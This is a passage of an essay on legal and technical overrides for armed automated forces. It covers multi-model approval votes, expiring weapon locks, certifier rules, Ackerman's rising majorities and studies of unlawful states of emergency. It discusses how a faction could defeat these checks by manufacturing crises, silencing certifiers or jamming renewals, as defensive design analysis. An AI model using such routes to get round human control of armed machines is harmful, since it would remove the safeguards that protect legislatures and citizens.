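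A faction would probably describe its plans as protective. Soldiers who surround a parliament can claim that they are defending it. Designers could address this by limiting where the machines can go as well as what they can be used for. The machines would stay a fixed distance from the legislature unless its presiding officer had invited them, whatever reason the commander gave.

An override could also lower the number of approvals required instead of removing the vote. In the earlier example of three models, requiring two approvals instead of three raised the chance of responding to a real attack from 73 to 97 percent. It also raises the risk of approving a false crisis. If each model wrongly approves 10 percent of false crises and their errors are unrelated, the share approved by the vote rises from 0.1 to 2.8 percent.

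Shared errors make the difference smaller. If half of each model's errors come from false reports that mislead all three, the share rises only from about 5.0 to 5.8 percent. The third vote adds little protection against misleading evidence, so the country loses little by giving it up in an emergency.

Requiring a third vote helps more against corruption, because a faction that controls two vendors can meet a two-vote threshold. But the two-vote threshold still protects against a faction that controls only one vendor. Even if that faction disconnected a second model, it would have to persuade the remaining honest model to approve, unless the override abolished the vote.

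Automatic expiry limits how long a mistaken override can last. The lock on a machine's weapons could open for one hour and then close unless it received a signed renewal. If somebody cut the connection, the weapons would lock when the hour ended. An enemy could disable them by jamming the renewals, so missile interception and similar defences should not depend on renewals. The number of renewals would also need a limit, or a faction could extend the override indefinitely.

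### Ackerman's rising majorities

Legislatures have used expiry dates for much longer emergencies. Roman dictators served at most six months and could not renew the term. According to Ackerman, about 90 men held the office over 300 years, and none broke this rule. Modern countries have been less strict. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its founding, because a simple majority of its parliament could renew it every year.

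Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency to last up to 90 days, with one extension of up to 60. Ackerman objects that the emergency then has to end even if the danger continues, which invites the government to break the law. His alternative, the "supermajoritarian escalator," allows further renewals but requires a larger legislative majority for each one.

The executive could act alone for at most one week if the legislature was in session, or two if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. A government would find it increasingly difficult to extend the emergency with only its own supporters' votes.

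South Africa's constitution contains a shorter version of Ackerman's scheme. A simple majority can approve the first 21 days and an extension of up to three months, and later extensions need 60 percent. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could supply the 240 votes for 60 percent alone. Under his scheme, it would have needed 14 votes from other parties at the 70 percent stage and 54 at the 80 percent stage.

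Ackerman also addresses who controls the information. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government would have to give these committees immediate access to all documents. The senators who investigated the Gulf of Tonkin incident had no such access. The committees would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, the legislature would hold an inquest with an opposition majority and publish a report within a year.

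He doubts that a strict definition of an emergency would be enough without these political checks. A president in a panic can always find lawyers to stretch the definition, and the public will pay more attention to his account of the danger than to the legal dispute. But if the president has to keep returning to the legislature for approval, the gap between the definition and the facts gives hesitant members a reason to vote no.

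Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks that frighten people but do not threaten the state's survival. He worried mainly that an emergency would last too long, but an automated force might do its worst damage in the first hour. If it could seize the government's buildings in 20 minutes, a week of unilateral power would be about 500 times as long as the seizure would take. The period of unilateral power would have to be much shorter for such a force, and limits on the scope of that power would matter more during this period than any future vote.

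Ackerman expects support to fade unless terrorists keep carrying out devastating attacks, so rising majorities also give a faction that has staged one incident a reason to stage another shortly before a vote. His scheme at least prevents a government from letting an emergency lapse and immediately starting again with a simple majority, because the required majority falls gradually after an emergency ends, on the same timetable by which it rose.

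### What cross-country studies have found

Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, so researchers can compare how governments use them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. An emergency was unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers, or continued it past the time limit. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency.

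This gives some support to narrow trigger conditions. So does a pandemic study by Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, which found that more permissive emergency provisions contributed to a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. But it also found that unlawful emergencies were more common among democracies and in countries with a better rule of law, whereas the earlier study found them more common under autocratic governments. Perhaps the pandemic put unusual pressure on democracies, or perhaps researchers find violations more easily where courts and journalists can report them.

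Making emergencies harder to declare may be less effective against manufactured crises than one would hope. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that easier procedures led to more emergencies over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. Manufactured crises would usually resemble political turmoil more than natural disasters. A leader determined to use political unrest may be willing to go through a demanding procedure, or to violate it.

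The amount of power an emergency gives the executive also seems to matter. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) treats natural disasters separately from terrorism and turmoil because a government's behaviour does not cause an earthquake. Its comparison for disasters covers up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. It scores constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on which powers it gains by doing so, such as suspending rights, censoring the media or dissolving parliament. For a given number of people affected, more people died in countries whose constitutions offered the executive more power. Ease of declaration made no clear difference to deaths overall.

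The association between emergency powers and deaths appeared whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Constitutional rules might influence how officials behave even when nobody invokes them. The deaths may instead result from other weaknesses in countries that grant sweeping emergency powers. The researchers controlled for income, type of government and region, but these controls cannot rule out every other difference.

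Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that countries took longer to return to normal when an emergency offered the executive substantially more power. This fits the case for limiting what an override releases, though none of the emergencies involved an automated force.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis. Explaining the earlier results in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they wrote that expert ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. When an episode of decline coincided with an emergency, democracy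 eventually collapsed 86 percent of the time.

These figures do not show how much of the decline the emergencies caused, because a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has more reason to declare an emergency. Suppose such leaders govern in 100 of 1,000 country-years, and a fifth of those 100 years end in erosion with or without an emergency, while no other years do. If these leaders declare emergencies in 20 of their 100 years and other leaders do so in 90 of their 900, erosion occurs in 4 of the 110 years with an emergency (3.6 percent) and in 16 of the 890 years without one (1.8 percent). Erosion is then twice as common in emergency years, even though the emergencies had no effect.

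Lührmann and Rooney allowed for differences in economic development and inequality, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure. In the 2019 version, they compared an emergency to a fever, a symptom that may also worsen the illness. A proper test of the causal claim would require a government to declare emergencies at random, which none would do.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a University of Chicago law journal, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by encouraging governments to build up repressive institutions and by poisoning politics, rather than through emergency powers. If so, a manufactured attack could help a faction even without triggering the override, because frightened voters and legislators might agree to weaken the ordinary rules.

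Governments can also avoid emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that executive decrees substituted for declared emergencies during the pandemic. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government issued numerous presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A faction facing a strict override might similarly try to pass off a domestic deployment as a training exercise or routine policing. The agreement rule would have to cover particular actions, such as moving armed machines into a city, regardless of what officials called them.

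### Delay and disabled certifiers

The same trigger conditions need not apply to every action. The main practical objection to strict ones is that they could paralyse a country's defence, since there is no time for an inquiry into the previous 90 days when a missile will land in ten minutes. Machines could be allowed to intercept the missile within seconds if two separate types of sensor detected it. A larger deployment could require two of the three models and a certifier outside the chain of command, and one that lasted more than a day could require the raw data, the inquiry and a vote in the legislature.

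This arrangement would still fail in some emergencies. A fast, violent uprising might require a domestic deployment before the legislature could meet, and machines limited to protective actions might not stop it. Human police and soldiers could provide some of the missing force if the country had kept enough of them. A government that had replaced nearly all of them with machines would face a harder choice between a broader override and the risk of being unable to respond.

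An attacker could also kill, detain or cut off the certifiers, so the override needs a rule for what happens when they don't respond, just as the agreement rule needs one for when a model doesn't respond.

Suppose there are nine certifiers and a faction controls two of them. If the rule requires a majority of those who answer, the faction can silence six of the other seven and win by two votes to one. If the rule always requires five approvals, the faction would have to deceive, coerce or replace at least three more certifiers, however many of the others fail to answer.

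A fixed requirement makes the override easier to block, since five silent certifiers are enough. The country could choose substitutes in advance and keep them in different cities, so one attack could not reach them all. Ackerman notes that Germany's constitution provides a joint committee for emergencies when parliament cannot meet. A small committee can assemble faster than a parliament, but a faction can also seize it more easily, so it should have less power than the full legislature.

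A more radical alternative is to have no legal override. Ackerman discusses a proposal by the law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials facing an extreme emergency should openly break the law and then ask the public to forgive them. This would keep emergency powers out of the legal system, and an official who broke the law without good reason would risk punishment. Ackerman fears that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue would stir up more panic and keep their powers. The proposal also assumes that people are physically able to break the law. If a machine's lock has no override, a commander can do so in an emergency only by defeating the lock, and a faction could use the same method.

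### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject much of the premise behind strict review and defend the view that constitutional limits should relax during an emergency. Deference lets the executive act quickly and decisively. They accept that it also lets the executive violate rights, but argue that violations intolerable in normal times become tolerable when the stakes are higher.

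*How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a blog post about their later book, summarises its further arguments that the executive is, on average, better at national security decisions than judges or legislators, and that even when it makes a mistake, there is little reason to expect the other branches to improve the result. The split decisions about the National Guard in Portland lend this some support, since judges applied the same standard to the same protests and reached opposite conclusions.

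Posner (2013) later argued that rules work best in routine, recurring situations. Emergencies are often unlike anything the rules' writers foresaw, so a precise trigger condition may exclude the attack that matters most. This is a serious problem for software, which can't make an exception for an unforeseen case. But nobody has to predict the next attack to write rules about who certifies an emergency, how long the override lasts and which buildings the machines must avoid.

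The argument for deferring to the executive's competence is strongest when the executive is trying to protect the country and knows more about the threat than anyone else. In a manufactured crisis, that knowledge makes deference dangerous. Yoon knew more about the drone flights than any judge or legislator, but he had a reason to conceal what he knew, so a court that deferred to him because he knew more would have helped him deceive it.

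Posner and Vermeule could reply that manufactured crises are rare and that judges should not hamper every honest government to stop an occasional dishonest one. If these crises are rare, a stricter trigger is worth much less, as the activation example shows. But the harm a single false activation could do also matters. Judges' traditional deference to governments in emergencies developed around human armies, whose members could hesitate or refuse, and an automated force may remove that protection.

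*Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, proposes that courts stop deferring to the government when there is reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. Courts would then review the important facts themselves, especially when the government invoked national security. Most honest governments would still receive deference. However, someone has to notice grounds for suspicion in time, and in August 1964 the reports that would have raised the most doubt were still inside the intelligence agency. A certifier for an automated force would therefore need access to the underlying evidence from the start, before anyone had shown that an official was lying.
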